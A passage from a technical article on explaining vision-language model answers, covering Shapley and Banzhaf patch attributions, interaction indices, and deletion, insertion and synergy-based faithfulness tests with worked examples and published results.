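Now suppose a coarser grid merges A and B into one patch. The model needs both this patch and C, so each gets 1/2. The merged patch's value is higher than the 1/3 that A and B had in total, and C's value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although neither the model nor the image has changed.

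The difference grows with more patches. Suppose the thrower covers nine patches, and any one of them is enough alongside the disc. The disc completes the evidence unless it comes first among the ten, so its value is 0.9, and the thrower's patches share the remaining 0.1. If the evidence instead requires all nine patches and the disc, each of the ten gets 0.1, so the thrower's total is 0.9. A finer grid therefore lowers an object's total score when any one of its patches is enough and raises it when all of them are required.

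Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, call this mismatch a conflict of attributions. They explain it by splitting the payoff into effects that belong to groups of inputs. In the example, A and C together contribute 1, B and C together contribute 1, and the group of all three contributes −1, which corrects the double counting when all are visible. The Shapley value divides each group's effect equally among its members:

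$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

After the merger, all three effects involve the same two players, the merged patch and C. The effects add up to 1, and each player gets half. The values changed because the Shapley value splits each effect equally among the players involved, and the merger turned two players into one.

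The Banzhaf value avoids the conflict for pairs. A and B have values of 1/4 each, and merging them gives a patch with their sum, 1/2. But the merge still lowers C's value from 3/4 to 1/2, and the equality doesn't extend to larger groups. Merging A, B and C gives a patch with a value of 1, while their separate values add up to 5/4.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a score for a group of inputs, based only on effects that involve the whole group. For A and B, the effects listed above give a score of −2/3, whereas the Shapley value of A and B merged into one patch is 1/2. The score also depends on how the payoff is split into effects. Zheng and colleagues allow effects that appear when *any* member of a group is visible, and including these can change the score for A and B to 1/3 with the same payoffs. They choose the split with the smallest total effect size, but these two splits tie.

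Zheng and colleagues also measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a model treats a group as a unit. In a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a text-only language model, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" scores 0.74, while "rivaling blair", which includes only half of the name "blair witch", scores 0.43. For a VLM, the measure could show whether the model treats the four patches that contain a disc as one object. But they tested only text models, small image classifiers and a Go-playing program, and they limited the text and Go experiments to ten inputs because of the computation required.

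To check how much a heatmap depends on how the image is divided into patches, an analyst can repeat the calculation with larger patches and compare the totals for the same regions. If a region's share changes from 10% to 50%, the heatmap alone isn't enough to determine how much that region contributed.

### What one number per patch hides

For two patches $i$ and $j$ with everything else masked, the interaction is

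$$v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between two patches measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier two-patch examples, every patch had a Shapley value of 0.4, so the heatmaps were identical, but the interactions have opposite signs. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 if either patch is enough and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 if the model needs both.

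In a larger image, the interaction can depend on which other patches are visible. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all coalitions $S$ of the other patches, again giving each coalition size equal weight:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S:\; i,j \notin S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-2)!}{(N-1)!}\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big].$$

When C and at least one of A and B are needed, the index is −1/2 for the pair A and B, and +1/2 for each pair that includes C. A heatmap shows a bright C and two faint patches. The index also shows that A and B can replace each other and that each works together with C.

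Li, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Grained Semantically Aligned Vision-Language Pre-Training*, define the index differently, as the Shapley value of the merged patch minus the value each patch would have if the other were removed from the game. For A and B, this gives 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, the same result. Subtracting the values on the original heatmap would give 1/2 − 1/6 − 1/6 = +1/6, which has the wrong sign.

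Li and colleagues use interactions to train image and text encoders, not to explain generated answers. They assume that patches showing the same object tend to have strong positive interactions. This holds when the model needs several patches to recognise the object. But if any one patch of a dog's face is enough to recognise the dog, the interactions between those patches are negative.

Interactions also affect which patches an analyst should select as evidence. Suppose patches A and B are redundant, so that either one alone or both together raise the likelihood by 0.6, while patch D independently raises it by 0.2. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The two highest-ranked patches, A and B, together raise the likelihood by 0.6, but A and D raise it by 0.8. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point for VLMs that generate answers in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful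 Visual Attribution*, and search directly for a good set of regions instead of taking the top of a ranking.

A 144-patch image has 10,296 pairs, far too many to estimate reliably from 1,000 model runs without further assumptions. An analyst can still test the 45 pairs among the ten highest-scoring patches, keeping the rest of the image intact. This takes 56 runs, including one with the intact image, ten with one patch masked and 45 with two masked. The results describe interactions near the original image, not the average that the index defines.

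### FIxLIP and the weighted Banzhaf value

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, the most developed use of interactions on images and text. FIxLIP explains models such as CLIP, which convert an image and a caption into vectors and calculate how similar they are. The players are the image patches and the caption's tokens, and the payoff is the similarity score, not the probability of generated text.

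FIxLIP approximates the payoff of each coalition by a constant, one term for every visible player and one for every visible pair:

$$\hat v(S) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} e_{ij}.$$

It finds the terms by regression on randomly masked inputs, in which each player is visible with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, every coalition has the same weight, as in the ordinary Banzhaf value. Higher values of $p$ give more weight to nearly complete inputs.

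Baniecki and colleagues prefer this weighting to Shapley's partly because they can choose $p$ to avoid inputs with so much missing that they no longer resemble normal data. Also, because each player is hidden independently, they can mask images and captions separately, encode each once, and compare every masked image with every masked caption. A thousand of each gives a million payoffs. This shortcut made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about five times faster. It is unknown whether Shapley's weights can be separated in this way.

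In one test, Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures into one image and wrote captions naming one to four of the objects shown. They measured the share of an explanation's interaction weight that was correct, meaning positive between a word and its own picture and negative between a word and the other pictures. A random explanation scores 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
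|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP with weighted Banzhaf interactions, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Methods with only one value per player can't link different words to different patches, so the test's design largely explains their low scores for four objects. XCLIP, an existing method that scores only word-patch pairs, does best with four objects. The results support using pairs, but they don't favour Banzhaf weights over Shapley's. In tests that removed parts of the input, $p = 0.7$ worked best when less than half was removed, and $p = 0.3$ worked best when more was removed.

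In one example of CLIP matching an image to its caption, the strongest pairwise interaction linked the word "doll" to a patch containing the written word "dollar". A heatmap might have highlighted that patch without showing which word it supported.

Only part of this approach carries over to generative VLMs. A VLM processes the image and question together, so each combination of masked image and masked text needs a separate run, which removes most of the speed advantage. Choosing $p$ would still help. At $p = 0.7$, about 101 of 144 patches would be visible on average, so the model would rarely receive a nearly blank picture. But the values would no longer add up to the image's total effect on the answer.

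### Would changing a bright patch change the answer?

People readily treat attribution scores as predictions of what would happen if an input changed. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Someone looking at a VLM heatmap may be tempted to infer that changing a bright patch would change the answer.

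If "changing" means masking, the inference can fail because the effect of masking one patch in the intact image has a weight of only 1/144 in that patch's Shapley value on a 144-patch grid. A value of 0.4 guarantees that uncovering the patch raises the likelihood by at least 0.4 in at least one coalition, since an average can't exceed its largest term, but that coalition may be a nearly blank picture. In the two-patch examples, masking a patch with a value of 0.4 lowered the likelihood by either 0 or 0.8. One extra run with only that patch masked measures the drop for a particular image. Even if the likelihood drops, the original answer may still be the most likely one.

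Kumar and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations, which is the same structure as C with A or B. If the beetle has both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. According to research they cite, people tend to explain the wings by the temperature, because the wings wouldn't have grown without it. The Shapley values rank temperature first but don't show that it is necessary while neither mutation is necessary on its own. The leave-one-out scores of 1, 0 and 0 do show this. A defender of Shapley values can reply that leave-one-out scores don't show that removing both mutations would also prevent long wings.

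Several papers raise a stronger objection, based on logic. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which exact Shapley values are nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because Shapley values average over all coalitions, including some that an explanation should exclude.

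Something similar can happen with patches. Suppose the likelihood of "Frisbee" is 0.9 whenever the disc is visible. When the disc is hidden, the likelihood is 0 if a tennis racket is visible and 0.1 otherwise. The disc alone is enough, so the racket belongs to no smallest sufficient set, and masking it in the intact image changes nothing. Its Shapley value is still −0.05, because it lowers the likelihood when the disc is hidden. Whether this is an error depends on whether the analyst is asking about the intact image or all coalitions. The proofs establish only that misleading cases exist, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common they are. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, still lists misleading importance scores among the limitations of Shapley-based methods.

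"Changing" can also mean altering what a patch shows, such as by making the disc brighter or replacing it with a ball. A Shapley value is even less informative here, because the game uses only two versions of each patch, intact and masked. Kumar and colleagues give a one-input example, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, whose average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, so the input's Shapley value is +2. Any change to $x$ would lower the output, since 2 is the maximum, even though the large positive value might suggest increasing $x$.

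Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalize this to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would give it.

Suppose an analyst wants to infer from the attributions whether increasing a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly concluding "raise", taken for the model on which the analyst's rule does worst. Specificity is the corresponding probability for "lower". The theorem states that

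$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit, so no rule based on the attributions alone can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the actual input fixed and changes it elsewhere. For a model with a single brightness input, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.8, the attribution is $f(0.8) - f(0)$. Changing $f(0)$ can produce any attribution, whether the curve around 0.8 rises, falls or stays flat. The theorem therefore requires a baseline outside the range of changes under study and a class of models flexible enough to contain such functions. Neural networks generally meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

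The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions may be more reliable for a trained VLM than for the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved each feature within 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP's predictions were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images. The image tests used single pixels and small classifiers, so they don't show how well the Shapley value of a 28-pixel patch predicts the effect of editing it in a VLM.

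The theorem doesn't cover masking itself, because a masked patch is the baseline. For any other change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs. A broad guarantee can require many runs. In their example, detecting more than 90% of cases in which small changes to ten features affect the output, with no false alarms, takes about 20,000 runs, which would take 50 minutes on a VLM at 0.15 seconds per run. A specific question needs far fewer runs. To find out whether the model would still answer "Frisbee" if the disc were a ball, the analyst can edit the photograph and run the model once.

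## Tests that delete or restore image regions

One edited photograph can show whether the model needs the disc to answer "Frisbee", but checking a whole heatmap takes a series of edits. In a deletion test, the analyst removes patches in order of attributed importance, highest first, and records how the likelihood of the fixed answer falls. An insertion test starts from a fully masked image and restores the patches in the same order. Both tests measure faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. According to Gu and colleagues, RISE, a masking method from 2018, made these tests central to explaining closed-box image models.

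### What the curves measure

Let $I_k$ be the image with only the top fraction $k$ of the patches visible, and $I \setminus I_k$ the image with that fraction removed. The usual summary of each test is the area under its curve:

$$\text{Del} = \int_0^1 P(A \mid I \setminus I_k, T)\,dk, \qquad \text{Ins} = \int_0^1 P(A \mid I_k, T)\,dk.$$

A good ranking has a low deletion area and a high insertion area. Suppose the likelihood of "Frisbee" is 0.90 on the intact photograph and falls to 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 as the analyst removes the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the patches. The deletion area is then 0.26. If restoring the patches in the same order raises the likelihood from 0.10 to 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90, the insertion area is 0.77.

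The insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.51 here, averages zero when patches are ranked at random. Removing a random 30% of the patches is the same as showing a random 70%, so the two curves are mirror images on average and have equal areas. A method whose difference is close to zero has therefore done no better than chance, even if its insertion area looks good.

Both tests use only the order of the patches. An estimator that made every Shapley value ten times too large would produce the same curves as a perfect one. A good result therefore doesn't show that the values are accurate.

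The areas also depend on the language prior. If the answer's likelihood is 0.85 with the text alone and 0.95 with the image, even an excellent ranking will have a deletion area near 0.85. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which trains VLMs with heatmaps as part of the reward, reduces this problem by rescaling the average log-likelihood so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact image scores 1. The rescaling makes answers easier to compare, but it magnifies noise when the image's total effect is small.

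*GLIMPSE* (2025), another method for explaining VLM answers, uses a similar scale and starts its insertion test from a blurred image. One of its baselines, attention rollout, combines attention weights across layers. This baseline has an insertion score of −0.089 when the test restores only the top 5% of patches, which means that restoring them made the answer less likely than it was with the whole image blurred.

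### ROAD and the results of Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues use ROAD, a testing framework that Rong and colleagues published in 2022. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When a whole block is missing, most of its pixels have missing neighbours too, so ROAD solves for all the missing pixels at once. This fills the block with a smooth blend of the colours around its edge, so a disc on a lawn becomes a soft patch of green.

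The framework removes pixels in two orders. "Most relevant first" is the ordinary deletion test. "Least relevant first" starts with the lowest-ranked pixels, so the likelihood should stay high for as long as possible. Once 90% of the pixels are gone in this order, only the top-ranked 10% remain. Reading the curve backwards therefore gives an insertion curve in which missing pixels are filled in from their neighbours.

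In one of three single-image examples, Zhu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about a traffic light. Removing the 10% of the image that the heatmap ranked highest lowered the answer's likelihood by about 0.6. Removing up to 80% of the image, starting with the lowest-ranked regions, had no significant effect.

They then tested all four of their models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?", and averaged the curves. Removing the top 10% of pixels sharply lowered the average likelihood. Removing the bottom 90% hardly lowered it, and in some cases raised it slightly. The likelihood can rise because some patches have negative values, so removing them makes the answer more likely.

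These results are useful because the test runs the VLM itself, not the small perceptron that produced the values. If the perceptron had learned nothing about the image, its top 10% of patches would rarely contain the evidence. On a 12 × 12 grid, 10% is about 14 patches. If the traffic light covers 14 patches, 14 chosen at random would include only one or two of them.

The size of the advantage is unclear because Zhu and colleagues report no results for a random order or a rival method in these tests. An object detector that marked the traffic light without using the VLM might do equally well on such questions. The published averages also combine "Yes" and "No" answers. When a model correctly outputs "No" for an absent object, hiding parts of the image may leave "No" just as likely, so the average curve could be steep even if many individual curves are flat.

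Rewording the questions in three ways, such as changing "Does this figure show ...?" to "Is there a ... visible in the image?", gave the same pattern. The correlations between heatmaps for different wordings most often exceeded 0.6, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Some of the remaining difference may come from sampling noise in the estimates. Zhu and colleagues don't give the correlation between repeated heatmaps for the same wording, which would be needed to separate this noise from the effect of wording.

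### Testing a masking method by masking

Shapley heatmaps and deletion tests are both computed by hiding patches and recording likelihoods. If they use the same mask, the deletion curve follows one of the many patch orders that the Shapley value averages over. The test can then confirm that the estimator found patches with large effects under that mask, but it can't show whether those effects come from the missing content or from the model's response to the mask itself.

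Suppose a model is given a picture of a snowboarder on a bright slope, and covering the snow with black squares makes the model less likely to answer "Yes" because the picture looks damaged. The snow patches will then get high Shapley values. A deletion test that also paints them black will lower the likelihood again and appear to confirm the heatmap.

ROAD fills the removed snow with the white of its surroundings, and the likelihood barely changes, which shows that the ranking was wrong. The steep curves on POPE are therefore evidence that the top-ranked patches don't get their scores mainly from the contrast of black squares. A group of black squares can also trace the shape of the object they hide, and ROAD reduces this problem by blurring the outline of the removed area.

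Changing the fill doesn't remove every weakness these tests share. If the question is about the colour of a bus and the top-ranked patches lie in the middle of its side, ROAD fills them with nearly the same colour, so the likelihood stays high and a correct heatmap looks wrong. Near the end of a deletion test, most of the image is smooth colour, which is as unlike a photograph as a grid of black squares, and the model's response may have little to do with the original evidence.

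For this reason, some researchers remove only a small part of the image. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reports results with 10%, 20% and 30% of the image removed, before the effects of large masks and unnatural baseline images dominate. It scores the words for objects in captions of COCO photographs and keeps the rest of the text fixed. *Saliency-R1* and *GLIMPSE* also stop at 30%. Stopping there makes the test more realistic but leaves most of the ranking unchecked. It can also miss redundant evidence, since an object that appears five times in an image may still be visible after the analyst removes 30% of it.

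### EAGLE: searching for the best order

EAGLE, the search method of Chen and colleagues, searches for a small set of image regions that is enough for the model to give its answer and without which the model no longer gives it. The regions are superpixels, irregular patches that follow edges and colours, and the main experiments use about 64 per image.

Let $V$ be the set of all regions and $p_t(S)$ the probability of the answer's $t$-th token when only the regions in $S$ are visible. EAGLE's objective has two parts, which Chen and colleagues call the insight score and the necessity score:

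$$F(S) = \underbrace{\sum_t p_t(S)}_{\text{insight}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \big(1 - p_t(V \setminus S)\big)}_{\text{necessity}}.$$

The first part of the objective is high if the chosen regions are enough for the answer, and the second is high if the rest of the image is not enough. There are too many subsets of 64 regions to test them all, so EAGLE uses a greedy search. It tries each region alone and keeps the one with the highest objective. It then tries adding each of the remaining 63, keeps the best, and continues until it has ranked all the regions. By the formula in the paper, that takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 evaluations.

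Each evaluation needs one run with the chosen regions visible and another with them hidden, so the total is 4,160 runs. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' count of between 4,090 and 4,250 for greedy search on VLMs. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of regions, so a 144-patch grid would need 10,440 evaluations, or about 20,900 runs. Zhu and colleagues use 1,000.

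The colours in EAGLE's heatmap depend on how much the objective changes at each step. They do not represent shares of a total or show negative values. A region that makes the answer less likely tends to come late in the ranking, where it looks much like a region with no effect.

The table gives EAGLE's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO captions. LLaVA-CAM combines internal activations with gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. IGOS++ is the mask-optimisation method that Xing and colleagues adapted for VLMs. TAM uses the activations linked to a single generated token, so it has no score for whole captions. The differences are calculated from the published areas before rounding.

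| Method | Insertion, caption | Deletion, caption | Difference | Insertion, object word | Deletion, object word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | −0.002 | 0.406 | 0.404 | 0.003 |
| IGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.013 | 0.409 | 0.381 | 0.028 |
| TAM | – | – | – | 0.386 | 0.416 | −0.030 |
| EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 0.142 | 0.640 | 0.205 | 0.435 |

EAGLE is better on every measure, but it takes 258 seconds per caption, compared with 15 for LLaVA-CAM and 36 for IGOS++. It needs only 16 GB of graphics memory, compared with 37 GB for LLaVA-CAM and 48 GB for IGOS++, because it calculates no gradients.

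On LLaVA-1.5, the rival methods score close to zero, which is the expected score of a random order. Chen and colleagues didn't include a random order, so their percentage gains over "the best baseline" don't show how weak the baselines are. EAGLE's lead over these methods is therefore weak evidence that it would beat a competent Shapley estimate. Rival methods do better on some other models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TAM's difference for object words is 0.260, and EAGLE's is 0.598.

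The gap is smaller for question answering. On MMVP, EAGLE's insertion and deletion areas for LLaVA-1.5-7B are 0.796 and 0.747, a difference of 0.049. Chen and colleagues say this is because the answers depend largely on reasoning and language priors. When they scored only image-sensitive tokens, the gap rose to 0.184.

### Why EAGLE does well on these tests

EAGLE is optimised for the tests used to judge it. Its insight scores, added up over the steps of the ranking, equal the sum of the points on the insertion curve. Its necessity scores add up to a constant minus the sum of the points on the deletion curve. Maximising the total objective therefore maximises insertion minus deletion, apart from small differences in how each study calculates the area under the curves. EAGLE's high scores show that its search works and that much better orders exist than those the other methods produce, but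 they are not independent evidence that EAGLE explains the model better.

An exact Shapley ranking has no such advantage. The earlier example had redundant patches A and B and an independent patch D. Suppose the likelihood is 0 with everything masked, 0.6 with A, B or both visible, 0.2 with only D visible, and 0.8 with D and at least one of A and B visible. The table shows the average of the likelihoods after each of the three steps.

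| Order | Average on insertion | Average on deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D (Shapley order) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A, D, B | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| D, A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The Shapley order does worse on insertion because B adds nothing after A, but it does better on deletion because removing both A and B destroys most of the evidence. It also has the best combined score, and a greedy search with EAGLE's two-part objective would choose the same order. A search that used only the insight score would choose A, D, B instead.

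The same trade-off appears when Chen and colleagues remove one part of the objective at a time, using captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The insight score alone gave an insertion area of 0.698 and a deletion area of 0.525. The necessity score alone gave 0.618 and 0.461. The two together gave 0.701 and 0.460. The tests therefore reward different kinds of ranking, and researchers who report only one can choose the one that favors their method.

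Greedy search can also miss evidence, for the same reason that KernelSHAP can when it starts with the smallest and largest coalitions. If the answer needs any two of three patches, every region scores the same at the first step, so the search has to choose its first region arbitrarily.

The usual mathematical guarantee for greedy search applies to submodular objectives, where each addition contributes less as the set grows. Patches that work only together break this condition because the second contributes more than the first, so the guarantee doesn't apply here. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may not be strictly submodular. *PhaseWin* (2026), which proposes a faster search, concludes that the classical guarantee cannot justify existing greedy attribution methods.

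### Comparisons without a Shapley method

None of the baselines in EAGLE or in the July 2026 VLM tests by Gu and colleagues, who study how to start such a search, uses Shapley values. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE (unrelated to VTRACE), samples 32 sets of ten regions each, keeps the best seven sets and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. After five rounds, a greedy search over the remaining regions starts from the best set found. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE.

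| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Model runs to build the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.756 | 0.774 | – |
| IGOS++ | 0.788 | 0.759 | – |
| PhaseWin | 0.909 | 0.525 | 1,540 |
| Greedy search | 0.915 | 0.484 | 4,250 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.917 | 0.469 | 4,100 |

Starting the search from a good set changes the areas only slightly, but all of the searches score much better than the two older methods. PhaseWin keeps most of the gain with about a third of the runs, so users who can do enough runs for a Shapley estimate no longer have to rule out search-based methods because of the number of runs alone.

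Gu and colleagues describe Shapley-style attribution as only moderately faithful, but they don't test it, even in their separate experiments on image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested the same model on the same dataset, but the two sets of results can't establish whether that description is right, because the studies report different quantities and remove image regions differently. One uses equal squares and ROAD's neighbour fill, while the other uses superpixels and a fixed baseline image. A search found no published test that scored a patch-based Shapley heatmap alongside EAGLE on the same VLM.

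Other recent comparisons leave the same gap or don't clearly fill it. *Saliency-R1* compares its heatmaps with those of six methods based on attention, gradients or activations, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1,000 images from each of three datasets. On COCO captions, its deletion score was 5.46% lower than the next best with 5% of the pixels removed, and 2.57% lower with 30% removed. *Tracing the Evidence* reports that VTRACE raises the average insertion score by 6.8% and lowers the deletion score by 9.3% when the tests alter only the image. Since VTRACE's Shapley step doesn't change the order of the patches, this result doesn't test a Shapley ranking of patches either.

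### When the text is enough

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that deletion and insertion are the wrong tests for VLMs. If the question alone makes the model certain of its answer, neither removing nor restoring patches has any effect. The deletion and insertion areas are then both 1, so every heatmap, even a random one, gets the worst possible deletion score and the best possible insertion score.

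They illustrate this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and use a box that a person drew around the racket as a stand-in for a perfect explanation. On such examples, the deletion curve stays almost flat, although the box marks the right object.

The flat curve may be correct, however. If the model would say "Yes" without seeing the racket, a box around the racket shows what a person would look at, but not what the answer depended on. The patches' Shapley values would correctly sum to nearly zero. Such questions can't be used to rank explanation methods, because every method gets the same score.

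Ky and colleagues also measured how well visual and textual tests agree. They twice ranked eight explanation methods and a random baseline by insertion minus deletion, first removing and restoring image patches, then doing the same with words of the question. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings put every pair of methods in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair, was −0.06 overall (p = 0.92). The rankings agreed on 17 of the 36 pairs.

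The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, and 0.50 on MMStar, whose questions were chosen to require the image. Neither differs reliably from zero with so few methods. The pattern fits the redundancy argument, but a simpler explanation for the disagreement is that a method can produce a faithful patch heatmap and still rank words poorly.

The visual test could hardly rank the methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where insertion minus deletion was between −0.005 and 0.008 for every method on all three datasets, including the random baseline. Redundancy is unlikely to be the whole reason. On POPE, Gu and colleagues found an order for the same model with an insertion area of 0.931 and a deletion area of 0.371, so the image clearly affected its answers. Either none of the methods that Ky and colleagues tested produced a good order, or their mask, a heavy blur that preserves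 the overall colours, left too much evidence visible.

### A score for the interaction of image and text

Ky and colleagues propose a different score, which they call synergistic faithfulness. An explanation method has to rank both the patches and the words of the question. For each fraction $k$, its top patches form one group, $I_k$, and its top words form another, $T_k$. The interaction between the groups, given a set $S$ of other visible inputs, is

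$$\Delta_k(S) = v(S \cup I_k \cup T_k) - v(S \cup I_k) - v(S \cup T_k) + v(S).$$

This is the interaction formula for two patches, with a group of patches and a group of words as the players. The score uses two settings, one with everything else hidden and one with everything else visible. If $R_k$ is the set of all remaining patches and words,

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{syn}} = \int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Delta_k(\varnothing) + \Delta_k(R_k)\big]\,dk.$$

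Suppose the likelihood is 0.9 when the model has both the racket and the question, and 0.1 otherwise. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, and a method gets a high score if it ranks the racket and the word "racket" early. If the question alone is enough, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0 whichever patches the method chooses, so the score doesn't identify the better heatmap. Such cases add nothing to the average, which is better than giving every heatmap a perfect insertion area.

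If the image alone and the text alone are each enough, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. A method that finds the decisive patches and words immediately then scores lower than one that finds them late. Ky and colleagues use this case to argue against the older tests. It is probably rare in question answering, since a model can seldom give the right answer without the question.

Ky and colleagues validated the score by comparing it with the Shapley interaction index on 200 examples. They couldn't compute the index with thousands of inputs as separate players, so they grouped the inputs into eight players. One player contained the top patches and another the top words. Each of the other six combined a sixth of the remaining patches with a sixth of the remaining words. Eight players form 256 coalitions, few enough to run them all. The rank correlation between the two measures was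 0.92, and the new score took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the index.

The two measures agree partly because they share terms. The index averages the interaction over every combination of the six background players, with equal weight for each of the seven possible group sizes. The new score uses only the smallest and largest sizes, which carry 2/7 of the index's weight. The correlation supports using the score as a fast substitute for the eight-player index, but it doesn't show how well either measure reflects interactions between individual patches and words.

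### The ranking, and who is missing from it

Ky and colleagues applied the score to LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a small InternVL model on RePOPE, MMStar and CVBench, which includes counting questions. They also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the explanation method from differences between VLMs, datasets and individual questions. The last column gives each method's estimated advantage over a random ranking.

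| Method | Main signal | Average score | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Attention | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Rollout | Attention | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Grad×Rollout | Attention and gradients | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input×Gradient | Gradients | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| GradCAM | Activations and gradients | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | Designed for VLMs | 0.081 | 0.008 |
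| TAM | Designed for VLMs | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | None | 0.073 | 0 |

The attention-based methods rank first, and the two designed for VLMs, TAM and LLaVA-CAM, rank last among the real methods. Ky and colleagues suggest that these two act too much like object detectors and pick out whatever is prominent. In one example, the question is whether the image contains a person. The person stands at the far right of a boat, but TAM and LLaVA-CAM put most of their weight on cattle in the centre.

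The differences between methods are statistically reliable but small. A random ranking gets more than 70% of the best method's score, and scores for individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14, several times the largest advantage. The order of the methods also changes with the dataset. Grad×Rollout leads on CVBench and MMStar but trails both GradCAM and Integrated Gradients on RePOPE.

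The table includes neither EAGLE nor any Shapley method. Ky and colleagues left out EAGLE and Xing and colleagues' method because both score only the image, while the new measure also needs a ranking of words. Zhu and colleagues' patch game would be ineligible for the same reason. Ky and colleagues also excluded two game-theoretic methods, FIxLIP and MultiSHAP, arguing that they were designed for simpler image-text encoders and that the long inputs of modern VLMs produce too many coalitions to handle.

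That second reason applies to exact calculation but not to sampling. Parcalabescu and Frank had already estimated Shapley values for both image and text inputs in VLMs that generate answers. A similar method could produce the two rankings, though running it on three full datasets would take far more computation than the attention-based methods need.

Even if a Shapley method also scored words, the test would measure something other than what a patch heatmap is meant to show. A patch can have a large Shapley value even if it and the question's words contribute independently and so have zero interaction. For example, Ky and colleagues exclude captioning because a fixed instruction such as "Describe this image" leaves no meaningful words to rank. A heatmap can still show which patches made the word "frisbee" likely in the caption, and an analyst can check it by removing those patches.

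## Comparison with what people point to

Deletion and insertion tests check a heatmap against the model's behaviour. Researchers also measure a heatmap's plausibility, which is how well it matches the parts of the image that people would use to answer the same question.

### Three patches from each person

Zhu and colleagues built a dataset for this comparison from POPE's images and yes-or-no question format. They divided each image into the same 12 × 12 grid as their attribution method and asked people to mark the three patches that most influenced their own answer. They asked for three because the evidence can be in several places, such as a cat's nose and ears, and because choosing a single patch demands more confidence. Annotators skipped an image if they thought the object was absent or if the object covered too many patches for them to settle on three.

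All 60 annotators had a background in computer science or statistics at master's level or higher. Each could do at most 100 tasks, and together they produced 6,000 annotations. Zhu and colleagues kept the 891 images that more than four people had annotated and took the three patches with the most votes in each.

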